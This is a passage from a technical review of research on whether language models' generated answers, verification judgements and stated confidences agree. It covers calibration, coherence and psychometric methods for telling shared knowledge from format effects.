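According to the paper's text, both corrections help on every task, but in its figures the no-question correction makes the correlation worse for Python. The other correction improves the Python correlation slightly, by about the size of the sampling error.

If a correlation of 1 means perfect consistency, the better correction closes about a third of the gap to it for instructions, a quarter for categories and 7 percent for Python. These shares are slightly too high, because they rely on choosing the better correction after seeing the results. They are still the best available estimate of how much of the measured gap was never inconsistency, which is less than half for each of these tasks. The rest may be real inconsistency, or it may come from poor stand-ins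 and from values of r that differ between answers.

The corrections also made the generator's scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For category examples, the wrong-answer correction raised the chance that a right answer outscored a wrong one from 67 to 81 percent. So the generator's probabilities held more information about which answers were right than the raw scores showed.

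Rodriguez and colleagues then trained models so that their corrected scores ranked answers in the same order as their verdicts. This raised the correlation between the two by up to 27 points over the best alternative and left the verdicts about as accurate as before. The gains were for ranking a fixed set of responses, not answers the models would write themselves. In the Python test, every correct solution also had upper-case variable names, so a model could learn to recognise correct solutions by those names.

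### Agreement as a game

An earlier method, from *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023), reconciles the two roles without any training by treating them as two players. A coin flip tells the generator to pick either a correct or an incorrect answer from a list of candidates. The discriminator sees only the answer and guesses which instruction the generator received. Both players score a point if the guess is right.

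The players could score perfectly by using a code that ignores the truth. Asked where Barack Obama was born, the generator might always pick "Nairobi" as the correct answer and "Honolulu" as the incorrect one, and the discriminator could learn to interpret these choices. Jacob and colleagues therefore penalise both players for moving far from the model's original probabilities. The players adjust their choices over thousands of rounds, and the method returns the answer they settle on.

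The generator does not start from the model's raw probabilities. Its starting score for an answer is

P(give) / [ P(give) + P(give as wrong) ]

which the method then rescales so that the candidates' scores add up to 1. By the identity of 2026, this fraction is exactly P(endorse) when r is 1. In the noble-gas example it is 0.95 for both helium and krypton.

Much of the method's benefit can come from this starting score. On the harder half of a set of grade-school science questions, LLaMA-7B got 47.3 percent right when options were ranked by raw probability, 56.5 percent with the starting score and 58.7 percent after the game. On MMLU, the starting score added almost nothing, and the game raised accuracy from 30.4 to 39.4 percent. The discriminator alone reached 40.4 percent.

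Making the generator and discriminator agree can also make answers worse. On a test of helpful, honest and harmless replies, LLaMA-13B's discriminator scored 69.2 percent alone, and the players scored 61.1 percent after the game. Penalising the discriminator more heavily for changing its mind, and the generator less, raised the result to 70.6 percent. To set the penalties this way, a tester would need to know in advance which role to trust more.

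## Do a model's stated probabilities match its answers?

Researchers use "confidence" to mean the chance that a model gives an answer, the chance that it endorses the answer, or the percentage it writes when asked how sure it is. They measure the first in two ways, so a tester can get four different numbers from a single question.

### Four numbers for one answer

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. The values in this table are illustrative and don't come from a real model.

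| Measure | How a tester gets it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer text | Multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the reply "Canberra" | 40% |
| Share of samples | Ask 100 times and count the replies that name Canberra | 73% |
| P(True) | Propose "Canberra" and read the probability of "True" | 85% |
| Written confidence | Ask the model to write how likely its answer is to be right | 95% |

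The first two numbers can differ without contradiction, because the model gives much of its probability to replies such as "The capital is Canberra". P(True) may be higher because the model tends to answer "True", or because seeing the name helps it. The written percentage is also text the model generates, and it may reflect a habit of writing high numbers. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right.

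Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being correct, and tested it on Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. When the proposed answers came from existing exams, the largest model's P(True) was close to the share of answers that were right, except near 0 and 100 percent, where it was overconfident. When the model judged its own answers without worked examples, P(True) was usually near 50 percent and a poor guide to accuracy. Giving the model twenty worked examples improved P(True).

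Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped on short questions. For a question about the third president of the United States, one such list contained Thomas Jefferson twice and three other presidents once each. The model can use the list as a rough version of the second measure, the share of samples, when it produces the third.

### Calibration and coherence

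A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Testers usually sort answers into groups by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average those differences to get the expected calibration error. This error can fall without any change in what a model knows. For example, Kadavath and colleagues found that training on human preferences made their models look badly calibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this.

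A model is coherent if its probabilities obey the rules of probability. For example, the probabilities it gives a claim and its negation must add up to 100 percent. A coherent model can still be wrong, as when it gives "Sydney is the capital of Australia" 90 percent and its negation 10 percent.

A calibrated model can also be incoherent. For example, a model could give a probability of 70 percent to each of 100 claims, 70 of which are true. It could then give 50 percent to half of the negations, 25 of which are true, and 10 percent to the other half, 5 of which are true. The model is perfectly calibrated on both the claims and the negations, but its probabilities for each claim and its negation add up to 120 or 80 percent instead of 100.

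Someone could exploit a model that gives a claim a 70 percent chance of being true and a 50 percent chance of being false. If the model bets at those probabilities, it pays 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is false. The seller collects $1.20 and always pays out $1. Philosophers call this a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) uses the size of the guaranteed profit to measure incoherence in stock market forecasts. Unlike calibration, this measure can be used before anyone knows the outcome. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) derives a compromise probability by averaging the log-odds that the two answers imply for the claim, which gives about 60 percent in this example.

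### Comparing the measures on the same answers

Studies disagree about whether written confidence or token probability better predicts accuracy, partly because an answer's token probability depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four question sets. They kept each answer and its written confidence fixed and computed the answer's token probability (the geometric mean over its tokens, to adjust for length) after different prompts. This probability averaged 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Most of the difference came from the instructions in the prompt, probably because a chat model that sees only a question tends to start a full sentence.

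The prompt also affected how well token probability ranked answers. A right answer had a higher token probability than a wrong one 57 percent of the time after the bare question and 76 percent of the time after the original prompt. The figure for written confidence was 70 percent, so whether it looks better than token probability depends on the prompt.

Written confidence was also unreliable. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers, the models' confidence in a right answer was on average only 5.6 points higher than in a plausible wrong one. Replacing one accepted spelling of a right answer with the standard one raised confidence by 11 points.

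*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's written confidence predicted whether it would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than written confidence did in models without reasoning, but written confidence did better in four of seven comparisons in reasoning models. A reasoning model has usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, so the probabilities of the final tokens reflect little of its earlier uncertainty.

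Combining measures can work better than choosing one. On mathematics problems, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) combined written confidence with agreement among samples. At the largest number of samples, the combined score was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 88 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for written confidence alone and 79 percent for agreement alone. This gain doesn't show that the two measures draw on different information, because combining two noisy readings of the same estimate would also help, as their errors partly cancel.

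Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, argues that some of these measures can't be estimates of a single underlying confidence because they respond to different things. In short conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, written confidence fell when the user just asked again, while the probability of the answer text often rose. Accuracy stayed flat. P(True) barely moved unless the user proposed a wrong answer, and it fell by an average of 85 points when the model gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

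That conclusion is too strong, because the measures could all reflect the same estimate, each distorted in its own way. For example, a repeated answer may become more probable only because its words already appear in the conversation. The experiment does show that testers can't substitute one measure for another.

### One estimate plus noise

Incoherent answers could still come from a single coherent estimate if something distorts it each time the model reports it. Psychologists developed this idea to explain human errors, and Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, applied it to GPT-4 and three other models. In the version they favour, the Bayesian Sampler, the judge has an underlying probability θ but can't read it directly. The judge draws N samples from it, counts how many contain the event, and then hedges towards 50 percent by adding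 β imaginary cases on each side:

average judgement = (N × θ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, an underlying 70 percent becomes 66 percent on average and an underlying 20 percent becomes 26, with individual judgements scattered around these averages. This hedging makes the judgements incoherent by a predictable amount. Suppose the underlying probabilities for a random day are 50 percent for rain, 40 percent for cold and 20 percent for both. If the judgements were coherent, each combination in the table would equal zero.

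| Combination | Underlying values | Average judgements |
|---|---|---|
| rain + cold − both − either | 0.50 + 0.40 − 0.20 − 0.70 = 0 | 0.50 + 0.42 − 0.26 − 0.66 = 0 |
| rain + cold without rain − either | 0.50 + 0.20 − 0.70 = 0 | 0.50 + 0.26 − 0.66 = 0.10 |
| rain without cold + cold without rain + both − either | 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.70 = 0 | 0.34 + 0.26 + 0.26 − 0.66 = 0.20 |

The error is β / (N + 2β), or 0.1, for each added term beyond the number of subtracted terms. The model also predicts that repeated judgements vary most for probabilities near 50 percent. A rival account, in which the judge misreads some samples and doesn't hedge, predicts the same averages.

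Zhu and Griffiths asked the four models about 24 pairs of events in 2025, half about the weather in England and half about politics. The errors grew with the number of excess terms, as they do in people, and repeated judgements varied most near 50 percent. Larger models made smaller errors.

These results fit the idea that a model has one estimate and adds noise to it, but they are weak evidence for it. Zhu and Griffiths point out that always answering 50 percent would produce the same pattern of errors at its largest. Anything that pulls answers towards the middle will therefore look similar. The results are also averages over many events, which can hide inconsistencies specific to one event.

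### What newer tests show about a single estimate

Under the noise model, a model's stated probabilities for a claim and its negation should still add up to 100 percent on average, because hedging shifts them in opposite directions. If the model rejects the claim with probability q, it should reject the negation with probability 1 − q, and both with probability q(1 − q), which is never more than 25 percent. In Li, He and Li's test, Qwen3.8-27B rejected both 41 percent of the time, which noise of this kind can't produce. A bias towards "no" on top of a single estimate could produce it, as could separate estimates for the claim and its negation.

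Potash asked some questions in three wordings to test whether the gap between a model's direct and calculated answers was noise, which would change sign between wordings, or a lasting inconsistency, which would persist in all of them. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 in log-odds, or about 6 percentage points for a probability near 50 percent. GLM's gaps mostly cancelled across the three wordings, leaving a lasting gap of 0.11, which is not distinguishable from zero. Gemini's lasting gap was 0.28.

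Hedging can leave a lasting gap because it distorts a direct answer and its component probabilities by different amounts, but such a gap should appear on most questions. DeepSeek V4-Pro was almost exact on most questions and consistently off on a few. The other models' lasting gaps also varied mainly from question to question, so no single correction would remove them.

One of DeepSeek's errors shows how such a gap can arise. The prompt gave test results for 300 batteries from two production lines, and the line affected both how technicians charged a battery and how well it lasted. When asked for the chance that a randomly chosen battery would last if charged slowly, the model gave 67 percent, the raw rate among the slowly charged batteries. Its separate answers about each line were exactly right and implied 60.5 percent. The two results came from different calculations, so random noise doesn't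 explain the difference.

Strong models nevertheless behave much of the time as if they had one estimate. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the culprit in a deduction game, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. For each case, they asked 16 separate questions. Three were about how likely something was, and 13 called for a decision, often the same one in different words. For example, a model could be told to screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3 percent, or offered a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise, and it should make the same choice either way.

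The researchers then tried to predict the decisions from the probability answers, and the reverse, using a single number z for each case:

log-odds of choosing "yes" = a + b × log-odds of z

Here a and b are fixed for each question, so a can account for a format bias. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time. Adding a second number for each case did not detectably improve the predictions. In the best models, the written percentage alone retained over 90 percent of the predictive power. Weaker models were less predictable, and they often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision.

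This is the best evidence for a single estimate, but the prompt contained almost all the information about each case. If a model had two separate estimates that both closely followed that information, they would be nearly equal, and the method couldn't distinguish them from a single estimate. The results might differ for facts that a model must recall.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found that models' decisions contained information missing from their written probabilities. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about it. In every combination of model and task, the decision was still statistically linked to the true diagnosis after accounting for the written probability, though often weakly. Using the decision along with the written probability improved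 predictions of the diagnosis by an average of 15 percent for Llama and 5 to 6 percent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, with wide margins of error for the latter two. Some combinations showed no improvement. Noise could also explain these results. If the written probability is an inexact report of the model's estimate, a decision based on the same estimate would contain some of the information the report left out.

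*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that stronger models are mostly coherent within a conversation but often break the rules of probability across separate ones. Agreement within one conversation is less informative than agreement across several, because a model that can see its earlier answers can make later ones match.

Much of the variation between separate conversations arises while the model reasons. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five different pieces of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case. Probability answers and decisions generally predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning. Two formats can therefore disagree because the model reached a different estimate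 each time, even if it reports each estimate accurately.

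## Can the pattern of answers show whether the formats share knowledge?

Researchers can test the three accounts using only a model's answers, because each account predicts which facts the model will get right in which formats. The simplest test sorts facts by whether the model got each one right in free response and in verification.

### What each account predicts

According to the shared-knowledge account, a model draws on the same stored facts in both formats, so a fact available in one should be available in the other. Noise will cause some mismatches, but these should disappear when a tester averages over many wordings. Any remaining difference should come from each format's biases and guessing.

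The graded-access account predicts that a model will often accept a name it can't produce. The model should rarely reject a name it has produced, because a fact stored strongly enough for free response is also stored strongly enough for verification.

Under the separate-knowledge account, a model can learn some facts only for free response and others only for verification, so mismatches can occur in both directions. Averaging over wordings would not remove these mismatches.

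### A table of 1,000 facts

In this made-up example, a model has a single store that holds 600 of 1,000 facts. It gets a stored fact right 90 percent of the time in either format. It never gets a missing fact right in free response, but guesses correctly half the time in verification. Its accuracy is therefore 54 percent in free response (540 facts) and 74 percent in verification (540 + 200 facts). If its errors on stored facts are independent across the two formats, it gets 600 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 486 facts right in both.

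A second model has the same accuracies but two unrelated stores of knowledge, so success in one format doesn't predict success in the other. It gets about 400 of the 1,000 facts right in both formats (1,000 × 0.54 × 0.74).

| | One store | Two independent stores |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both formats | 486 | 400 |
| Right only in free response | 54 | 140 |
| Right only in verification | 254 | 340 |
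| Wrong in both formats | 206 | 120 |
| Total disagreements | 308 | 480 |

The first model gives conflicting answers on 308 facts even though it has only one store of knowledge, so a disagreement rate of 31 percent is not evidence of separate knowledge. The gap between 308 and 480 suggests that a tester could tell the models apart by counting disagreements, but this works only if the other model's two stores are unrelated.

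### How separate stores can imitate a shared one

Two stores in the same model are unlikely to be unrelated, because both learn from the same training text.

Suppose that 500 of the facts are common and 500 are rare. The model's store for free response holds 450 common facts and 90 rare ones. Its separate store for verification holds 480 common facts and no rare ones, and the model guesses on the rest. Within each group, whether a fact is in one store is independent of whether it is in the other.

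| | Common facts | Rare facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in free response | 450 | 90 | 540 |
| Right in verification | 490 | 250 | 740 |
| Right in both | 441 | 45 | 486 |

The totals match the one-store model exactly, and so do the disagreements.

A tester can reduce this problem by comparing only facts that are about equally common. This requires access to the training text, which is public for some open models. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, used such models to study whether a model knows a fact under every name for a person or thing. Models were more accurate when the name in the question appeared more often in the training text. Adding the number of times the text mentioned the person or thing under any name often improved predictions of accuracy. Frequency may link formats in the same way that it links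 names.

The table also can't distinguish shared knowledge from graded access. One model might hold 600 facts strongly enough for both formats and 100 more strongly enough only for verification, with the same 90 percent accuracy as before. A second model might hold all 700 facts equally well but make more errors in free response, getting 77 percent of them right. Both models would get 486 facts right in both formats, 54 only in free response, 294 only in verification and 166 in neither. Asking the free-response questions again would distinguish them, because the first model would be right both times on 486 facts and the second on only about 417.

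### Comparing a change of format with a change of wording

Repeated questions also provide a baseline for disagreement. For a given fact, let p be the chance that the model is right when asked in a random free-response wording, and q the same chance in verification. Two free-response wordings then give different results with probability 2p(1 − p), and two verification wordings with probability 2q(1 − q). One wording of each kind gives different results with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

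excess disagreement = (p − q)²

averaged over all the facts. This quantity would be zero if the change of format had no more effect than a change of wording.

In the one-store example, two free-response wordings disagree on 108 facts and two verification wordings on 308, an average of 208. The two formats disagree on 308 facts, an excess of 100 over that average. All of the excess comes from guessing on the 400 missing facts. With the same noise, the excess is about 270 for the two independent stores and 178 for the two stores that imitated a shared one, so this test can distinguish both cases from a single store. But no test based on answers can distinguish a single store from two stores that hold the same facts with the same strength.

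These calculations assume that the model guesses independently for each wording. A model that replies "true" whenever it is unsure violates this assumption, so testers need a true and a false claim for each fact.

Hua and colleagues provide a baseline for how much results vary when the prompt changes. They showed that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring, then had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under twelve prompts. For 73 percent of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. The figure was 88 percent for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 52 percent for GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Agreement across all six sets was 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which implies that two randomly chosen prompts gave different results on at most 9 percent of questions.

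Scoring should be equally careful in each format being compared, because a scoring error in only one will look like an effect of format.

The baseline also depends on which rewordings the tester includes. Nishida and colleagues found that Pythia-12B, an open model without instruction tuning, gave different results on 23.7 percent of question pairs in which only the subject's name changed. It identified David Guetta as a DJ but Jack Back, one of Guetta's pseudonyms, as an actor. The Jack Back question is not a pure paraphrase, because it also tests whether the model knows who he is. Small changes to a prompt can also have a large effect on a model with little practice at answering. For Jang and colleagues' model trained only on statements, changing the end of a list-style request from a colon to "is" raised accuracy on capitals from 0.2 to 81.4 percent.

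Combining several wordings hides the disagreement between them. The main results of Liu and colleagues combine paraphrases by majority vote, so they don't provide a baseline. Majority voting also corrects occasional slips but not guesses. With a majority vote of three, a model that answers a question correctly 90 percent of the time would be right 97 percent of the time, but a model guessing between two answers would still be right only half the time.

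*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) proposes a more generous rule for multiple-choice questions scored by the probability of each option's text. A model counts as having the knowledge if at least one of several wordings of an option gets a high probability. This rule would fail for true-or-false verdicts, because a model that guesses on three wordings is right at least once 87.5 percent of the time.

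### Correcting correlations for unreliability

Noise also weakens the correlation between results in two formats. Psychologists correct for this using the reliability of each test, which is the correlation between two equivalent versions of it. Here the versions would be different sets of wordings in one format. The correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of format 1 × reliability of format 2)

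For example, if the observed correlation is 0.56 and the formats' reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.56 / √(0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.75. By this estimate, the formats are more closely related than they appear from the raw correlation, but not perfectly.

In the one-store example, right and wrong results in the two formats have a correlation of 0.395. Two free-response wordings correlate at 0.783. Two verification wordings correlate at 0.200 because of guessing. The corrected correlation between the formats is 0.395 / √(0.783 × 0.200), which is 1. The stores that imitated a shared one also have a correlation of 0.395, but their corrected correlation is 0.69.

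A corrected value below 1 does not prove two stores. In the graded-access example, with 600 strong facts and 100 weak ones, the corrected value is 0.80. The weak facts count as known in verification but unknown in free response, so the two formats don't rank the facts in quite the same way.

The correction can't turn a very weak relationship into a strong one. The trivia correlations of 0.13 and 0.19 that Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues found would rise only to 0.26 and 0.38, even if the generator and validator scores each had a reliability of just 0.5.

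### One factor or several

Item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of a question, provides a more complete test. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, give its standard formula, in which a test-taker of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

P(right) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

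Here b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and c is the chance of guessing right. To study formats within a single model, a tester can treat each fact as a test-taker and each prompt as a question, so that θ represents how strongly the model has stored the fact.

The same fact strength can produce different accuracy in two formats. If a fact has strength 1, a free-response prompt with b = 2, a = 1 and c = 0 gets the right answer 27 percent of the time, and a verification prompt with b = 0, a = 1 and c = 0.5 gets it 87 percent of the time.

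A one-factor model gives each fact a single strength, θ, for all formats. The shared-knowledge account, in which formats differ in noise and guessing, and the graded-access account, in which they also differ in difficulty, are both one-factor models. A two-factor model gives each fact one strength for free response and another for verification, and estimates the correlation between them. If that correlation is 1, the second factor is unnecessary. Because the two-factor model's extra parameters always let it fit the existing data at least as well, a fair comparison has to penalise those parameters or test both models on new data.

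Education researchers run this comparison on human exams. *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017) fitted one-trait and two-trait models to students' answers on a science test. The two-trait model did not fit better overall, so the study concluded that a single ability was enough to explain the answers.

Researchers have applied these methods to language models, but usually with whole models as the test-takers. Dhar and colleagues analysed about 100 models on translated versions of the same questions. The correlation between a question's difficulty in two languages averaged about 0.5. On mathematics questions, it ranged from 0.72 for German and Russian to 0.19 for French and Telugu. They also looked for questions that became harder or easier in translation after allowing for the overall difficulty of each language. The same method would work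 for comparing formats.

Such studies need many models. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) had 29 models and 428 questions, too few models for a standard factor analysis. Such studies also can't show whether a model uses the same knowledge in both formats. If models that do well in multiple choice also do well in free response, one factor will describe the models, even if each of them stores its facts separately for each format.

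A shared factor can also reflect response habits. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models. One component accounted for 47.1 percent of the variation in scores between models. It partly reflected how readily the models claimed to have inner experiences and how far they gave socially desirable answers, rather than the traits the questionnaires were designed to measure. A shared factor across formats could similarly come from how common the facts are or from a tendency to agree.

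### Separating bias from sensitivity

Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, called sensitivity, from its readiness to say "yes", called the criterion. Psychologists developed it to study perception. If H is the share of right answers that a model accepts and F the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

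where z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A negative criterion is a lean towards "yes".

In Davidson and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 accepted 82 percent of right answers and 36 percent of wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity of 1.27 and a criterion of −0.28. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 mini got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as its sensitivity rose from 0.65 to 1.16, but it also leaned more strongly towards "yes", as its criterion moved from −0.23 to −0.76.

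Sensitivity in one format can also predict accuracy in another. If a model uses the same evidence for verification and multiple choice, a sensitivity of 1.27 in verification predicts that it will pick the right one of four options about 64 percent of the time. A score far from that, after correcting for any preference for certain answer letters, would count against the idea that both formats use the same evidence.

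Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, attempted this kind of comparison with three small models. One measure of sensitivity came from how well the probability of a model's free answer separated its right answers from its wrong ones, and the other came from four-option questions. The second measure was about 1.9 units higher on average. The correlations between the two across five subject areas were positive but not statistically significant.

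The result is weak evidence, partly because two of the models got 94.5 and 97.5 percent of the four-option questions right, which left little room for differences between subjects. The automatic marker also missed about 30 percent of correct free answers in a human check. And the two measures test different abilities, recognizing when one's own answer is wrong and picking the right answer from a list.

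Cacioli also found that the evidence for right answers varied more than the evidence for wrong ones. The simple formula for d′ assumes equal variation, so when the variation is unequal, a change in the criterion can look like a change in sensitivity. A tester can check whether the variation is equal by measuring acceptance rates at several confidence levels instead of one.

Signal detection can also show that a failure is not due to bias. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open models, before and after the training that turns them into assistants, whether German texts were written by people or by AI. The models' answers often ranked human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Laubrock points out that a bias towards answering "human" affects all the texts alike, so it can't reverse their order.

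### Interactions and the scale of measurement

Another test asks whether some facts lose more than others when the format changes. It fits the formula

score = average + fact effect + format effect + interaction + noise

where the interaction is whatever is specific to a particular fact in a particular format. Paraphrases provide the estimate of noise. If one store serves every format and each format simply makes all facts harder or easier by a fixed amount, the interaction should be zero. Elhelo and colleagues found a clear interaction in the open model OLMo-3-7B.

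But an interaction can depend on the unit of measurement. In this example, free response lowers the log-odds of a right answer by exactly 2 for every fact, compared with cloze.

| Scale | Common fact, cloze to free response | Rare fact, cloze to free response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 3 to 1 (falls by 2) | 0 to −2 (falls by 2) |
| Probability | 95% to 73% (falls by 22 points) | 50% to 12% (falls by 38 points) |
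| Log-probability | −0.05 to −0.31 (falls by 0.26) | −0.69 to −2.13 (falls by 1.43) |

The interaction appears in probability and log-probability but not in log-odds. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, made the same point about scale in experiments on human memory. A researcher measures the probability of a response but wants to know about something underlying it, such as the strength of a memory, and the conclusion depends on how the underlying quantity maps onto the probability.

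Elhelo and colleagues measured log-probabilities, so their test could detect an interaction even if formats had perfectly additive effects on log-odds. The size of the interaction also depended on the scale. It accounted for 23 percent of the variation when they adjusted probabilities for chance and 41 percent when they did not.

Some interactions remain under any change of scale. Suppose a model does better on fact A than on fact B in free response, but better on B than on A in verification. Stretching or squeezing a scale never changes the order of two values on it, so this reversal appears on every scale. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, show that the smallest effect in a two-by-two design is always ambiguous. An interaction between two facts and two formats is therefore informative only if it is larger than at least one of the overall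 differences, between the facts or between the formats.

### State-trace analysis

State-trace analysis, also from psychology, looks for reversals without assuming any scale. The tester plots accuracy in one format against accuracy in the other for groups of facts that differ in, for example, how often the model saw them in training. If a single strength determines both accuracies, the points should lie on one rising curve, whatever its shape. The method therefore allows for graded access, unlike the corrected correlation, which falls below 1 when the curve bends.

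Suppose that a model scores 30 percent in free response and 70 percent in verification on facts it has seen as statements, and 50 and 62 percent on facts it has seen as questions. The second group is higher in free response but lower in verification, so no rising curve can pass through both points, and at least two things must differ between the groups.

Those two things don't have to be stores of facts. Jang and colleagues' two models show a similar reversal between two kinds of cloze prompt. The model that had practised five forms of request did far better than the statement-only model on list-style prompts but worse on "The city that is the capital of X is" (80.1 against 89.5 percent). A single strength can't explain both differences, but the models had learned the capitals equally well by every measure the researchers tried. The models differed in their earlier training in how to respond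 to requests.

In this example, the statement-only model gets every list prompt wrong, so its score on them gives no information about which capitals it knows.

### Sharing the same wrong answer

Wrong answers can be more informative than right ones. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital in free response and also picks Sydney from a list, it may be drawing on the same mistaken knowledge in both formats. Scoring answers only as right or wrong would miss this match.

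Two formats can give the same wrong answer by chance. If each format gives Sydney in 60 percent of its errors, Melbourne in 30 percent and Perth in 10 percent, independent errors will match 46 percent of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01). The tester therefore has to estimate how common each wrong answer is for each question.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured repeated errors by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. They varied each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it or reordering its options. In 60 percent of the cases where a model was wrong, its answers to the variants largely agreed, and in 78 percent of those cases they were identical. The study shows that errors can be stable, but most of the variants kept the question's format, so it doesn't show that errors carry over between formats.

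In the same study, the two models were both consistently wrong on 159 items, compared with the 45 expected if their errors were independent. The models come from different companies and share no store of knowledge, but they probably learned from similar text and may find the same questions confusing. Two formats of one model could share errors for the same reasons, even if they don't share knowledge. To allow for this, a tester could compare one model's free responses with another model's multiple-choice answers and check whether errors match more often within a model than between models.

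### Tests that researchers have not yet run on formats

No published study appears to have compared one-factor and two-factor models of answers about the same facts across query formats, or to have applied state-trace analysis to those answers. None seems to have reported reliability-corrected correlations between formats or systematically compared wrong answers either. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) comes close in design because it varies the paraphrase, format, context and language of the same items, but it compares the model's internal representations, not its answers.

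Some of the tests may need no new experiments, because Elhelo and colleagues tested 230 facts in all their formats and paraphrases at 105 points in the training of OLMo-3-7B. Those data are enough to estimate reliabilities and to plot one format against another as the model learns.

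## Do models know facts that they cannot produce when asked?

A model that answers a question wrongly may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by scoring many candidate answers instead of only the one the model gives, or by checking whether the model can complete the passage that probably taught it the fact.

### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

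*Inside-Out* measures knowledge by how well a model ranks right answers above wrong ones. A tester collects plausible answers to a question, including different names for the same thing, and scores each one using the model. The measure is

knowledge = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

A result of 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and random scores would give about 0.5. The result depends on the scoring method, so a model's measured knowledge can be higher with one method than with another.

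In the paper's example, Gemma-2-9B is asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Candidate | Probability of giving it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines (wrong) | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
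| Stellantis (wrong) | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The two right answers and four wrong ones form eight right-wrong pairs. Ranking answers by the model's probability of giving them puts "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so it orders three of the eight pairs correctly. P(True) does better, although it ties "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group", and a tie gets no credit. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly, but it scores both right answers below 50 percent, so using it as a true-or-false judge would mean rejecting all six candidates. Knowledge in this sense is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, which may or may not amount to belief.

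### Answers that rank first but never appear

The study used about 1,700 questions that asked whom a person married, who wrote a book, which label represents a musician or which company makes a product. These questions have too many possible answers to guess easily. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B each answered every question 1,000 times. The researchers added the reference answer whenever a model had not produced it, which happened on 64 percent of questions. They scored the candidate answers by the probability of the answer text, by that probability adjusted for length, by P(True), and by a probe that read the model's activations after it processed the question and candidate.

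The paper defines a model as having hidden knowledge when a score based on its activations ranks answers better than every score based on its output probabilities. A probe on the activations beat all three output-based scores for every model and subject. Its relative advantage over the best of them averaged 40 percent. For example, raising the share of correctly ranked pairs from 50 to 70 percent would be a 40 percent gain. The advantage was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. P(True) always beat the other two output-based scores, so the models ranked answers better when judging them than when producing them.

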